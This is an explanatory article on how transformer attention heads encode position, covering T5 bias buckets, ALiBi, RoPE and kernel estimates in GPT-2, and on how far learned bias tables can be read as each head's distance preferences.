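# Reading learned positional biases in transformer attention heads as distance preferences

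## How position enters an attention score

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel to copy information from some tokens to others. Attention depends mostly on content in some heads and mostly on position in others, where nearly all of it goes to the token just before the current one, or to the last few tokens, regardless of the text.

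One family of models learns a small table with a number for each distance between two tokens. When a head compares two tokens, it adds the number for their distance to the attention score. Whether the table can be read as a record of each head's distance preferences depends first on how position enters attention. Transformers do this in several ways, most of which produce no such table.

### What a head computes

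Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, set out the design. From each token's vector a head computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying with three learned matrices. To settle how much token *i* reads from token *j*, the head takes the dot product of *i*'s query with *j*'s key, a single number that grows as the two vectors line up. Vaswani and colleagues divide it by the square root of the vectors' length *d* (64 in their model, so they divide by 8). Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that large ones leave the next step with almost no gradient to learn from. The result is the attention score, which many papers call the logit:

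$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The next step is the softmax, which turns all the scores for one query into positive shares that add up to 1. These shares are the attention weights:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}$$

The head then averages the value vectors using the attention weights. A model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens, so a causal mask sets their scores to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of exactly zero.

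*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "residual stream" for the vector that each token position carries through the layers. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's embedding (its starting vector) and the outputs of all earlier layers. The paper also shows that the heads in a layer are independent and additive. Their outputs are usually described as being concatenated and multiplied by one large matrix, but this is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own block of that matrix and adding the results to the stream.

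A head's weights can be divided into two parts. The query and key matrices matter only through their product, the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices matter only through their product, the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. To show that the two can be considered separately, Elhage and colleagues imagine running an attention-only model twice, recording the attention weights on the first run and holding them fixed on the second. On the second run, the output is a linear function of the tokens, and only the OV circuit is still computed. Anything a model adds to the attention score belongs to the QK side, so even a perfectly readable table of distances would not show what a head does with the tokens it attends to.

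### Content score plus bias

The most direct way to make a head sensitive to distance is to add a number that depends on the offset alone. The offset is the key's position minus the query's, *j* − *i*, so the previous token is at offset −1:

$$s_{ij} = c_{ij} + b_{j-i}$$

Here *c* is the content score, the part that comes from the query and the key, and *b* is the bias. Take the tokens "the cat sat", with "sat" as the query and some invented numbers:

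| | the | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Content score | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight from content alone | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Bias | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Score | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Weight | 0.114 | 0.844 | 0.042 |

On content alone, the head would attend mostly to "the", but the bias moves most of the weight to "cat". Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, the gap of 3 between the biases of "cat" and "the" multiplies the ratio of their weights by e³, about 20. Adding 5 to every bias in the row would not change any weight, so an entry in a bias table can only be interpreted by comparing it with the others. The bias multiplies a ratio already set by the content scores, so a large enough content score can outweigh it. If "the" had started with a content score of 8, it would have kept 98% of the weight despite the bias.

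The causal mask fits the same formula, with a bias of minus infinity at every positive offset. In *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021) also use the formula to build a hard window, with a bias of 0 up to some distance and minus infinity beyond it.

### Absolute positions, added to the input

Without a mask or some positional signal, attention ignores word order. The survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) states this as an identity: shuffling the input tokens shuffles the output vectors in the same way but doesn't otherwise change them. A causal mask breaks this symmetry because the tenth token can attend to ten tokens and the second to only two, but the mask doesn't provide a fine measure of distance.

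Vaswani and colleagues' remedy was to add a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer. They built these vectors from sines and cosines of different wavelengths, and also tried learning one vector per position, with nearly identical results. GPT-2 and GPT-3 use the learned kind. Write *e* for a token's embedding, *p* for its position vector and *M* for the head's QK product, and the first layer's score splits into four terms (leaving out the scaling and layer normalization, a step that rescales each vector before the head reads it):

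$$(e_i + p_i)^\top M (e_j + p_j) = e_i^\top M e_j + e_i^\top M p_j + p_i^\top M e_j + p_i^\top M p_j$$

The last term doesn't depend on the words, so one can compute it from the weights. The result is a grid over pairs of positions rather than a list of distances. The architecture doesn't force the entry for tokens 4 and 5 to match the entry for tokens 499 and 500, even though both pairs are one step apart, but training can make them match. With sinusoidal vectors, shifting by a fixed number of positions applies a fixed rotation, so a QK product that contains the right rotation selects the same offset at every position. Elhage and colleagues found a few heads in their one-layer models that strongly prefer certain relative positions, including one that attends to either the current token or the previous one.

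Reading the grid also requires approximation. The full model normalizes the sum of embedding and position before it reaches the head, so the two contributions can't be separated exactly. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) gives the need to approximate this step as the main reason additive embeddings are harder to handle than a bias on the score. From the second layer on, the stream also contains more than an embedding and a position vector, which adds to the difficulty.

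### Relative positions, added to the score

Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani (2018), in *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations*, dropped the position vectors from the input and learned a vector *a* for each offset instead. The head adds it to the key:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j + q_i \cdot a_{j-i}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Offsets beyond a clipping distance share the vector used at that distance. In translation experiments by Shaw and colleagues, the choice of distance hardly mattered as long as it was above 0. With a distance of 0, which removes all information about order, the model scored 12.5 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality. It scored 25.5 with a distance of 1, and between 25.8 and 25.9 with every distance tested from 2 to 256. Shaw and colleagues suggest that stacking several layers may carry precise position information beyond the clipping distance of a single layer.

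The second term depends on the query as well as on distance, so the same head can favour offset −1 for one token and offset −5 for another. The weights do contain a table indexed by distance, but its entries are vectors, and each gives a number only through a dot product with a query. Li writes the score of Transformer-XL, a 2019 model, as four terms. One depends only on distance and could be tabulated, while another combines distance with the query, as in Shaw and colleagues' scheme.

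Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, reduced each vector to a single number. Their model, T5, adds a learned scalar to the score for each offset, which is the *b* in the formula above. This scheme lets one read a learned table of distances straight from the weights, and passing its entries through a softmax gives something that looks like a preference over distances. But the way T5 stores the table introduces two complications.

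The first is that T5 does not have a number for every offset. It has 32 per head, and it sorts offsets into 32 buckets. The code in TransformerLens (2025), a software library for interpretability research, gives the rule with a maximum distance of 128. In two-way attention, where a token may also read later tokens, half of the buckets go to each direction. Distances 0 to 7 have their own bucket. For a larger distance *D* the bucket number is

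$$8 + \left\lfloor 8 \cdot \frac{\ln(D/8)}{\ln(128/8)} \right\rfloor$$

with 15 as the ceiling, plus 16 if the key comes after the query. A key 20 tokens back gives 8 · 0.916 / 2.773 = 2.6, which rounds down to 2, so it falls in bucket 10. The whole assignment works out as follows:

| Distance in tokens | Bucket, key at or before the query | Bucket, key after the query |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
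| 1 to 7 | 1 to 7 | 17 to 23 |
| 8 to 11 | 8 | 24 |
| 12 to 15 | 9 | 25 |
| 16 to 22 | 10 | 26 |
| 23 to 31 | 11 | 27 |
| 32 to 45 | 12 | 28 |
| 46 to 63 | 13 | 29 |
| 64 to 90 | 14 | 30 |
| 91 and beyond | 15 | 31 |

The table therefore has separate entries for offsets −3 and −4, but −17 and −22 share an entry, as do −100 and −5,000. Bucket 16 is for keys that come after the query at distance 0. No such keys exist, so its value never affects attention. With a causal mask, all 32 buckets cover the one remaining direction, so distances 0 to 15 each have their own entry and the last bucket starts at 113.

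The other complication is that layers share biases. Raffel and colleagues give each head within a layer its own biases, but for efficiency they use the same biases in all layers. The stored table has 32 rows and one column per head, and column 5 serves head 5 in every layer. With 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 heads share 12 columns. Each column is thus a compromise among 12 heads that have different query and key matrices and read from different depths of the residual stream, so it is a mistake to call it the preference of any one of them. Other models with scalar biases need not share them across layers. Chaabouni and colleagues trained a variant with a separate set of biases for every head in every layer, so each column belongs to a single head.

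ALiBi also adds a number to the score, but it learns nothing. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, subtract a penalty proportional to distance:

$$s_{ij} = c_{ij} - m_h \, |j - i|$$

The slope *m* differs from head to head, running from 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256 in a model with eight heads. At equal content scores, the steepest head's attention halves about every 1.4 tokens of distance and the shallowest head's about every 177. Because the slopes are fixed before training, one can compute every head's distance biases without inspecting the model, but these biases give no evidence about what training produced. The method was meant to help models handle texts longer than those in training. Press and colleagues tried trainable slopes but abandoned them because they made models worse at this.

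### Rotation

Rotary positional encoding (RoPE) splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. It adds nothing to the input or to the score. Each pair turns at its own rate. In the usual setting, the fastest turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian (Barbero, Vitvitskyi et al., 2024, *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*).

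When the head takes the dot product, the two rotations partly cancel and only their difference survives. For a pair with rate θ, whose query and key arrows stood at angles α and β before the rotation, the contribution to the score is

$$|q|\,|k| \cos\big(\beta - \alpha + (j-i)\,\theta\big)$$

up to the usual scaling. Position enters through the offset alone, as in T5, but inside a cosine that also contains the query and the key. Suppose θ is 1 and both arrows have length 1. If they start out aligned, the contribution is 1 at offset 0, 0.54 at −1 and −0.42 at −2. If the key's arrow starts one radian ahead of the query's, the peak moves to offset −1, with 0.54 on either side. The formula for position is the same in both cases, and the favoured distance is different.

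Barbero and colleagues prove that with RoPE, for any nonzero query and any distance, some key makes the attention largest at exactly that distance. This is evidence against the common belief that RoPE makes attention fade with distance. Attention does fade when every query and key is the same constant vector, but with random Gaussian queries and keys, the expected score is zero at all distances. The distances a head favours in a RoPE model come from its query and key matrices together with the vectors they act on, so there is no table to read them from. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* points out that even with the query held fixed, the ratio of attention between two given tokens can change with their positions.

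### What current models use

RoPE is now the most widely used method of encoding position. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) calls it predominant and lists the LLaMA, PaLM and DeepSeek families as using it. Li's table of designs published through August 7, 2026 also lists Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen3. Li's single-author survey was completed with help from the coding assistant Codex and is not an ideal source on any one model, but other 2026 papers agree that RoPE is predominant.

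Models now vary more in how they handle position. According to Li, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5 rotate only part of each query and key and leave the rest without position; GLM-5 rotates 64 dimensions and leaves 192 unrotated. Kimi K3 puts no explicit position into the queries and keys of its standard attention layers and relies on its recurrent layers to convey order. There is no public information about how GPT-4 and Qwen3.8-Max handle position.

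Additive biases remain in limited use. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) lists MPT and BLOOM, two open model families from 2023 and 2022 respectively, as users of ALiBi. *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026) reports no known use outside research for three later additive schemes, one of which learns its bias as a function of distance, and suggests extra computation as a reason. Slower training may also have limited adoption of the T5 bias. Press and colleagues found that it at least halved training speed in their setup, although they cite another benchmark, on different hardware and software, that put the loss at 8.7%. The T5 bias, with its readable table, is thus mostly found in T5 and its relatives. For the large models now in use, researchers have to estimate a head's distance preferences by other means.

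## Reading a learned bias table as a distance preference

Suppose every token that a head can see has the same content score *c*, and there is one token at each offset. The attention weight at offset *d* is then

$$w_d = \frac{e^{c+b_d}}{\sum_k e^{c+b_k}} = \frac{e^{b_d}}{\sum_k e^{b_k}}$$

because every term contains the factor $e^c$, which cancels. The softmax of the biases remains. This is the head's distance preference, the way it would divide its attention between near and far tokens if none of them stood out by content.

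On real text the content scores differ, and the exponential turns the sum of content score and bias into a product. Bianchessi, Aguirre and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Attention Mechanism*, prove this as a theorem. Write *u* for the weights the head would give on content alone and *v* for its distance preference. Then

$$w_{ij} = \frac{u_{ij}\, v_{j-i}}{\sum_l u_{il}\, v_{l-i}}$$

In the earlier example of "the cat sat", *u* is 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the biases −1, 2 and 0 give a *v* of 0.042, 0.844 and 0.114. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives 0.114, 0.844 and 0.042, the same weights as before.

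A prior in Bayesian statistics multiplies the evidence in the same way, so Bianchessi and colleagues call *v* a prior over positions. They describe T5's table as an empirical distribution of this kind. The name can mislead, though. Averaging a Bayesian's posteriors over all the data she expects to see gives back her prior, but a head's average attention on real text can be quite different from its distance preference, because content scores may also favour some distances.

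Only differences between biases matter, so the sign of a single bias means nothing by itself. A bias of −1 is a strong preference if all the others are −4. *KERPLE* (Chi, Ramadge and colleagues, 2022), which learns how fast each head's penalty grows with distance, relies on the same fact. Its theory requires adding a large enough constant to every bias, but the constant never has to be calculated. *ConvPE* (2026), which learns a static bias for each of the last 128 offsets, including the current token, reports "self-enhancement" in the first layer, where the current token's bias is +0.59, and "self-suppression" in all but one of the deeper layers, where it is negative. These labels are reasonable only because the biases at the far end of the window are close to zero in most layers, which makes zero a usable baseline. The figures are also averages over heads, so an individual head could do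 the opposite.

With a causal mask, the softmax should include only visible offsets. Entries for later tokens never affect the output, so they receive no gradient to move them from their starting values. Including them would give them a meaningless share of the total weight and reduce the shares of the visible offsets.

### Peaked heads in a model trained on SCAN

Chaabouni and colleagues used the softmax of a head's biases to describe what the head had learned, and called it the head's "preference" over relative positions. They were studying compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Their main test was SCAN, an artificial dataset of about 27,000 examples in which a model translates commands such as "turn left twice" into sequences of actions. In the SCAN-jump split, the training data contain "jump" only on its own, while other verbs appear in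 various combinations. The model is then tested on commands like "jump twice".

Transformers do badly at this. Earlier work found that a convolutional network, in which each layer combines only nearby tokens, reached 69.2%, so Chaabouni and colleagues tried to make the transformer more like one.

Their first change was a gate on self-attention. Each layer multiplies its attention output by a learned number between 0 and 1 before adding it to the residual stream. In preliminary experiments, gates in the encoder, which processes the command, often ended training between about 0.12 and 0.38. Gates in the decoder, which produces the actions, ranged from about 0.55 to 0.99 and rose with depth.

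They then combined the gate with one of three changes to attention. One replaced attention with convolutions, and another used the hard window described earlier, with a fixed span. The third used a T5-style bias, learned separately for every head in every layer and capped at a span *s*. Each head has 2*s* + 1 numbers, one for each offset from −*s* to *s*, and all tokens further away share the number at the nearer end. They tried spans of 2, 4 and 6.

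Accuracy in percent was as follows. SCAN-around-right is another split, which tests a combination of two modifiers that never occur together in training.

| Model | SCAN-jump | SCAN-around-right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 3.4 ± 2.0 | 97.6 ± 1.5 |
| Gate | 17.2 ± 5.8 | 85.2 ± 10.0 |
| Gate and convolutions | 25.7 ± 20.4 | 38.4 ± 7.8 |
| Gate and fixed span | 33.6 ± 9.5 | 97.6 ± 1.3 |
| Gate and learned biases | 43.0 ± 9.5 | 92.6 ± 2.8 |

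The errors are one standard error of the mean over three random seeds. Each figure is for the best hyperparameter setting, so the table shows each design's achievable performance rather than its typical performance.

To see how the learned biases were being used, Chaabouni and colleagues took the best setting for SCAN-jump and picked the most accurate model trained with it, which scored about 60%. They applied a softmax to each head's biases and plotted the results. Quite a few heads had strong preferences for fixed relative positions, and they list those dominated by particular positions (counting from 0):

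| Layer | Encoder heads | Decoder heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 4 |
| 1 | 4, 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3, 7 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2, 6, 7 |

That makes 14 peaked heads out of 64, since the search grid and the head numbers imply four layers of eight heads on each side. Chaabouni and colleagues give no numerical threshold for including a head in the list. They report that these heads favour an offset inside the span more often than one of the capped entries at its ends.

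They conclude that several heads use the biases to attend locally, and they take this as support for a connection between local attention and the compositional generalization SCAN requires. They also find that some other heads have large biases for distant positions, and suggest that being free to attend beyond the span could explain why learned biases did better than a fixed one.

### How much the SCAN result supports

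This model's weights show that some heads learned sharply peaked biases, but it is much less certain that these biases are connected to generalization.

The jump from 3.4% to 43.0% comes from two changes. The gate alone adds 13.8 points, and the biases add another 25.8. With three runs on each side and a standard error of 11 on the difference, the gain from the biases is not significant at the usual 5% level. The biases also don't seem to work alone, since in preliminary experiments without the gate, none of the changes to attention improved on the plain transformer. The same pattern appears in a translation test of whether models put French adjectives and nouns together in combinations absent from training. The share of sentences containing both target words rose from 0.64 for the plain transformer to 0.70 with the gate and 0.73 with the gate and biases.

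The evidence for an advantage of learned biases over a fixed span is even weaker. The difference is 9.4 points with a standard error of 13.4, and the error bars overlap. It may be noise rather than an effect of heads that favour distant positions.

Chaabouni and colleagues show biases only for the best of three runs. If the three average 43% and the best scores about 60%, the other two average about 35%. Plots of the other two would let readers check whether peaked heads are more common in models that generalize well. The weaker models may have just as many. This is plausible because SCAN has only local dependencies between tokens, as they note, so heads that attend locally would help a model fit the training data whether or not it generalized to "jump twice". They also didn't ablate any of the 14 heads to see if accuracy fell.

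The fixed-span result is arguably better evidence for locality than the plot, since it comes from imposing locality and measuring the effect. But the gain over the gate alone is uncertain, at 16.4 points with a standard error of 11.

### When one entry covers many tokens

Capping creates a separate problem for this reading. Suppose a causal head has a bias of 3 at offset −1 and 0 at every other entry, and the last entry covers offset −4 and everything further back. Suppose also that 100 tokens are visible, all with equal content scores.

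| Offset | Bias | Softmax over the five entries | Visible tokens | Actual share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.2% | 1 | 0.8% |
| −1 | 3 | 83.4% | 1 | 16.9% |
| −2 | 0 | 4.2% | 1 | 0.8% |
| −3 | 0 | 4.2% | 1 | 0.8% |
| −4 or further | 0 | 4.2% | 96 | 80.6% |

The softmax over the table gives the previous token 83% of the attention, and in the text it gets 17%. The softmax over entries treats the last one as a single token when it stands for 96. To find the share that an entry *k* receives in a text of known length, one has to weight it by the number of visible tokens it covers, *N*:

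$$\text{share}_k = \frac{N_k\, e^{b_k}}{\sum_m N_m\, e^{b_m}}$$

The preference remains, since the previous token still gets 20 times as much attention as any other single token, but the head's output is now mostly an average of distant tokens. At 1,000 visible tokens, the previous token's share drops to 2%. To keep that share at 83% with 100 visible tokens, the head would need a bias of 6.2 instead of 3. So two heads with gaps of 6 and 10 can look nearly identical in a softmax plot but behave very differently in a long text.

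Content can outweigh the bias here too. If one distant token has a content score 3 higher than the rest, it ties with the previous token at 14.5% each. How often such a gap occurs depends on the spread of the head's content scores, which isn't in the table. *When Attention Goes Blind* makes the related point that a steep ALiBi slope works much like a sliding window, but one whose width also depends on the size of the content scores and hence on the data.

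Dilution should be mild in the SCAN encoder. The example commands that Chaabouni and colleagues print are one to seven words long, so the capped entries cover only a few tokens. Dilution matters far more for T5. In *Attention Alignment and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation*, Chi, Fan and Rudnicky (2023) plotted learned biases from the encoder of Flan-T5-XL, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They found that head 1 favours nearby tokens, while head 27 suppresses them and leaves distant ones accessible. Since T5's layers share their biases, each plot applies to that head number in every layer. The plots are for a query in the middle of a 15,000-token text. By the bucket rule given earlier, two of the 32 entries cover all the tokens at least 91 positions away in either direction, which is about 99% of the text. The plot for head 27 can therefore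 show a preference for far over near, but no preference among distant tokens. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) still uses T5's buckets, for the relative-position part of a new encoder.

Chi and colleagues also measured how attention in Flan-T5-XL flattens as texts get longer. On a task where the model has to find one line in a long list, the largest attention weight per query averaged 0.27 at 512 tokens and 0.11 at 15,000. They counter this by dividing all attention scores by a temperature below 1, which widens the gaps between them. A temperature of 0.5 would turn the bias of 3 in the example into a 6 and raise the previous token's share among 100 from 17% to 80%. Choosing the temperature so that the largest weights match those on short texts raised the average retrieval accuracy of the smaller Flan-T5-Large from 76% to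 92%, though the biggest model gained only one point. The temperature makes the distance preference much sharper while leaving the stored table unchanged.

A learned bias can still act as a distance preference, at least on a task that requires nothing else. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) trained small models to retrieve the token at a fixed distance. A T5-style bias learned to select any of the distances tested. ALiBi, whose penalty only grows with distance, succeeded at distance 1 but scored 0.11 to 0.13 at distance 2, where chance was 0.05. With the T5-style bias, accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.44 when sequences got longer, as one would expect if more tokens compete with a bias of fixed size.

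### Position inside the content score

A flat bias can understate how much a head depends on position, just as a peaked one can overstate it. A head whose biases are all equal has a uniform distance preference, but it attends purely by content only if its content scores carry no information about position.

In the SCAN models, the token representations carry some position information from the first layer on. Chaabouni and colleagues note that their model with all biases at zero is the ordinary transformer, which adds position vectors to its input. A head in these models could have a flat bias and still use those vectors to attend to the previous token.

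T5 adds no position vectors, but a causal mask is enough to let positional information into the residual stream. *Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers* (Li, You et al., 2023) cites earlier findings that decoder-only models learn positional information without any explicit encoding. A head in the first layer could produce such information by spreading its attention evenly over all visible tokens. The first token would then get 1/2 of the attention at the second position and 1/100 at the hundredth. If the first token has a distinctive value vector, the head's output contains a quantity that shrinks steadily with position, which later layers can use.

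Now imagine that by some later layer the stream contains a number *p*, equal to the token's position, and also its square. A head can compute the content score

$$c_{ij} = 2(p_i - 1)\,p_j - p_j^2 = (p_i-1)^2 - (p_j - p_i + 1)^2$$

as an ordinary dot product of a query $(2(p_i-1),\,-1)$ and a key $(p_j,\,p_j^2)$. The term $(p_i-1)^2$ is the same for every key, so the softmax cancels it. The other term is 0 at offset −1, −1 at offsets 0 and −2, and −4 at offset −3. With no bias at all, this head gives the previous token 57% of its attention, and because the penalty keeps growing with distance, the share barely changes however long the text is. Trained models may well represent position in some messier way. The construction only shows that nothing in the architecture prevents a head with a flat bias from being a previous-token head.

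The same reasoning limits what one can infer from a peaked bias. Training adjusts the sum of the content score and the bias. If the content score can represent some function of distance, adding that function to the content score and subtracting it from the bias leaves the attention weights unchanged. Two models that behave identically can therefore have different bias tables. Reading the bias as a distance preference becomes less safe with depth. It is safest in the first layer of a model with no position vectors, where the content score compares bare token embeddings and only the bias depends on distance.

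### Other learned biases

Several later methods replace the table with a formula or a small network, which gives each head fewer numbers to learn and a value at every distance. How much a plot of the result can reveal depends on the shapes the formula allows. With *D* for distance in tokens:

| Method | Bias at distance *D* | Shapes available to a head |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | A separate number for each bucket | Any, down to the width of a bucket |
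| KERPLE, logarithmic version | −*r*₁ ln(1 + *r*₂*D*) | Falls with distance |
| BAM, with its centre fixed at 0 | −(*D*/α)^β | Falls with distance if β is positive, rises if β is negative |
| FIRE | A small network applied to *D* and the query's position | Almost any |

KERPLE heads can't prefer offset −3 to offset −2, whatever data they are trained on, so the absence of such heads in a KERPLE model isn't evidence about language. In *KERPLE*, Chi and colleagues summarize each head by an "effective length", the distance at which its bias drops below −2. They chose this threshold because a bias of −2 multiplies a token's weight by about 0.135. Heads trained on OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages, had longer effective lengths than heads trained on GitHub code or scientific papers. Chi and colleagues suggest that web text is harder to predict, so the model needs more context.

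The comparison between datasets is sound because the formula and model size stay the same, but the lengths themselves are harder to interpret. On every dataset, the logarithmic version gave longer lengths than a version using a power of distance, so the lengths partly reflect the choice of formula. They also ignore how many tokens lie beyond the cut-off, even though 2,000 tokens at a multiplier of 0.135 carry as much weight as 270 at full strength. As printed, the KERPLE formula also divides the bias by √*d* along with the query-key product. KERPLE's heads have *d* = 64, so a bias of −2 would enter the softmax as −0.25 and multiply the weight by 0.78. If the code follows the printed formula, the effective lengths are much too short. In general, anyone applying a softmax to stored biases first needs to check whether the model rescales them.

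FIRE, the method of Li and colleagues, allows more varied shapes. They plotted the biases of all heads in selected layers of a model trained on web text and found both local heads and "anti-local" ones, which favour distant tokens. Together with head 27 in Flan-T5-XL, this is good evidence that models don't always learn to favour nearby tokens when the bias can take other shapes. But each FIRE plot holds for only one query position, here the 128th token. For query positions beyond a learned threshold, the network's input is the logarithm of the distance divided by the logarithm of the query's position, apart from a learned scaling constant inside both logarithms. If the constant is 1 and the threshold is below 128, a peak 10 tokens back for the 128th token moves to 29 tokens back for the 1,000th. Li and colleagues also tried sharing the biases across layers, as T5 does, and log perplexity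 at the training length rose by only 0.05 (from 3.05 to 3.10; lower is better), so layer-specific distance preferences apparently didn't improve that model much.

Bianchessi and colleagues give the most thorough of these readings, because they compare the learned biases across several models and also look at attention. Their method, BAM, learns α and β separately for each of 192 heads in a model of about 120 million parameters. After training, the heads fell into three clusters: one with positive shape parameters, which resembled ALiBi, one with values between −0.6 and 0, and a smaller one with values below −0.6. The clusters reappeared with training texts of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and at other model sizes, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one run.

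Bianchessi and colleagues then ran the model on an 841-token prompt with a passkey near the beginning, followed by 768 tokens of filler. A head with β near 1 attended to its immediate neighbours. A head with β at or below 0 attended instead to distant tokens, including the passkey. In these examples, the bias correctly predicted whether the head would attend near or far, but it couldn't have predicted attention to the passkey in particular. For example, with α = 10 and β = −0.5, the bias is −3.2 one token away, −1 at ten tokens and −0.1 at a thousand. This gives a token a thousand positions back about 21 times the weight of an adjacent one, but it barely separates distant tokens from one another, so any strong preference among them has to come from the content score.

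*Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) plots the learned biases for every head and layer of its models, including one that also uses RoPE, and finds that they have an appreciable effect only within about 100 tokens. In the model with RoPE, the query-key product varies with distance even in the first layer, so a softmax of the biases captures only part of a head's distance preference.

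## Recovering distance preferences in models without a bias table

Models such as GPT-2 and Llama have no bias table, but one can still estimate a head's positional kernel by splitting the attention score into a part that depends on position and a part that depends on content, then applying a softmax to the positional part alone. The estimate is only as good as the split, which works fairly well in the first layer of GPT-2 and much less well in models with RoPE.

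### Averaging out the content

Gibson (2025), in *Positional kernels of attention heads*, worked mainly with GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The method assumes that a head's key for the token at position *j* is a sum of two vectors:

$$k_j = P_j + E_j$$

*P* is fixed for each position and is the same in every text. *E* is everything else, ideally the content. The score for a query *q* then splits into two terms, and the exponential turns their sum into a product, just as it does with a learned bias. The kernel is the softmax of the position term:

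$$\kappa_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot P_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_l e^{q \cdot P_l/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Multiplying each κ by its token's content factor, $e^{q \cdot E_j/\sqrt{d}}$, and rescaling gives the attention weights. Bianchessi and colleagues derived the same product for additive biases, with the distance preference in place of κ.

To estimate *P*, Gibson runs the model on about 500 texts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and averages each head's keys at each position. If the average token content is the same at every position, each average equals *P* at that position plus the same constant vector. For a given query, that vector adds the same amount to every score, so the softmax cancels it. Gibson then chooses a query, takes its dot product with each averaged key, and applies the softmax.

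Unlike a bias table, a kernel depends on a query, so it could in principle have a different shape for every query. Gibson plotted kernels for the successive tokens of a Bible chapter and found that their shapes stay much the same, which is why one can speak of *the* kernel of a head. The evidence is visual, and Gibson gives no number for how much the kernels vary.

A kernel also differs from a head's average attention, even when the split is exact. Suppose a head sees two tokens and its kernel gives the nearer one 90%. If each token's content score is +2 or −2 with equal chance, the nearer token's average share is only 73%. Content scores that favor the farther token can take away most of the nearer token's share, but scores that favor the nearer token can add at most 10 percentage points.

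### Three shapes in GPT-2 small

Gibson sorts the first layer's kernels into three types. A head's name gives its layer and then its number, both counted from 0.

| Kernel | Heads |
|---|---|
| Local, with a sharp drop after about five tokens | 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 |
| Slow decay | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.10 |
| Close to uniform | 0.5, 0.11 |

Earlier work grouped heads 0.1, 0.10 and 0.5 together as duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to earlier copies of it, but the kernels separate 0.5 from the other two. The kernels of 0.1 and 0.10 decay, so those heads should favour nearby copies, while 0.5 should attend to copies about equally at any distance. Gibson notes that 0.1 and 0.10 were more active than 0.5 in a study of how GPT-2 works out which of two people in a sentence receives something, and suggests that they help with grammar while 0.5 finds distant repeats for later induction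 heads. This is reasonable, but the kernels alone can't confirm it.

An earlier post, *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, describes six first-layer heads that share an exponential decay over roughly 50 tokens. If this means a factor of *e* every 50 tokens, such a head would give a copy 10 tokens back about 45 times the weight of a copy 200 tokens back. When the distant copy is the only one, the head can still attend to it if the match in content is strong enough.

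### The effective token count

The first version of Gibson's post, from April 2025, also reduces each kernel to a single number, the effective token count:

$$\text{ETC} = \frac{1}{\sum_j \kappa_j^2}$$

A kernel spread evenly over *m* tokens has *m* terms of 1/*m*², which sum to 1/*m*, so the count is *m*. A kernel that falls by a factor of *e* every 50 tokens has a count of 100. In an eight-head ALiBi model, with equal content scores and a long text, the steepest head would have a count of about 4 and the shallowest about 512.

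Later heads often attend to the first token of a text when they have little to contribute, so Gibson leaves out roughly the first five positions. The printed formula starts the sum at position 5, which is correct only if one first rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1, as Gibson's explanation requires. For example, if a kernel has 90% of its weight on the first five tokens and the other 10% spread evenly over ten tokens, its count without rescaling would be 1,000 instead of 10.

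The count measures how widely a kernel spreads its weight, so a kernel fixed on a token 300 positions back has the same count as one fixed on the previous token. Large weights also dominate the count. A kernel with half its weight on the previous token and half spread evenly over 1,000 others has a count of 4, similar to that of a local head, although half of its attention is global.

The formula comes from a bound on variance. The denominator of a head's softmax is, up to a constant, a kernel-weighted average of content factors. If the factors at different positions are independent and each has variance *V*, the average has variance at most *V*/ETC. A head with a broad kernel and little sensitivity to content therefore has a nearly constant denominator within one kind of text. Gibson used this approximation to replace six first-layer heads with a fixed weighted sum over tokens and to calculate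 from the weights which tokens activate each of the layer's 3,072 neurons. About 100 neurons passed a threshold, and most respond to a recognizable topic, language or sentiment. One separates British from American spelling. This is good evidence that one can treat the denominators as constant, with an error that Gibson puts at up to 25% for the worst heads. It is weaker evidence for the exact shape of the kernel, because the kernel only scales a token's effect on a neuron by distance, while the OV circuit determines which tokens matter.

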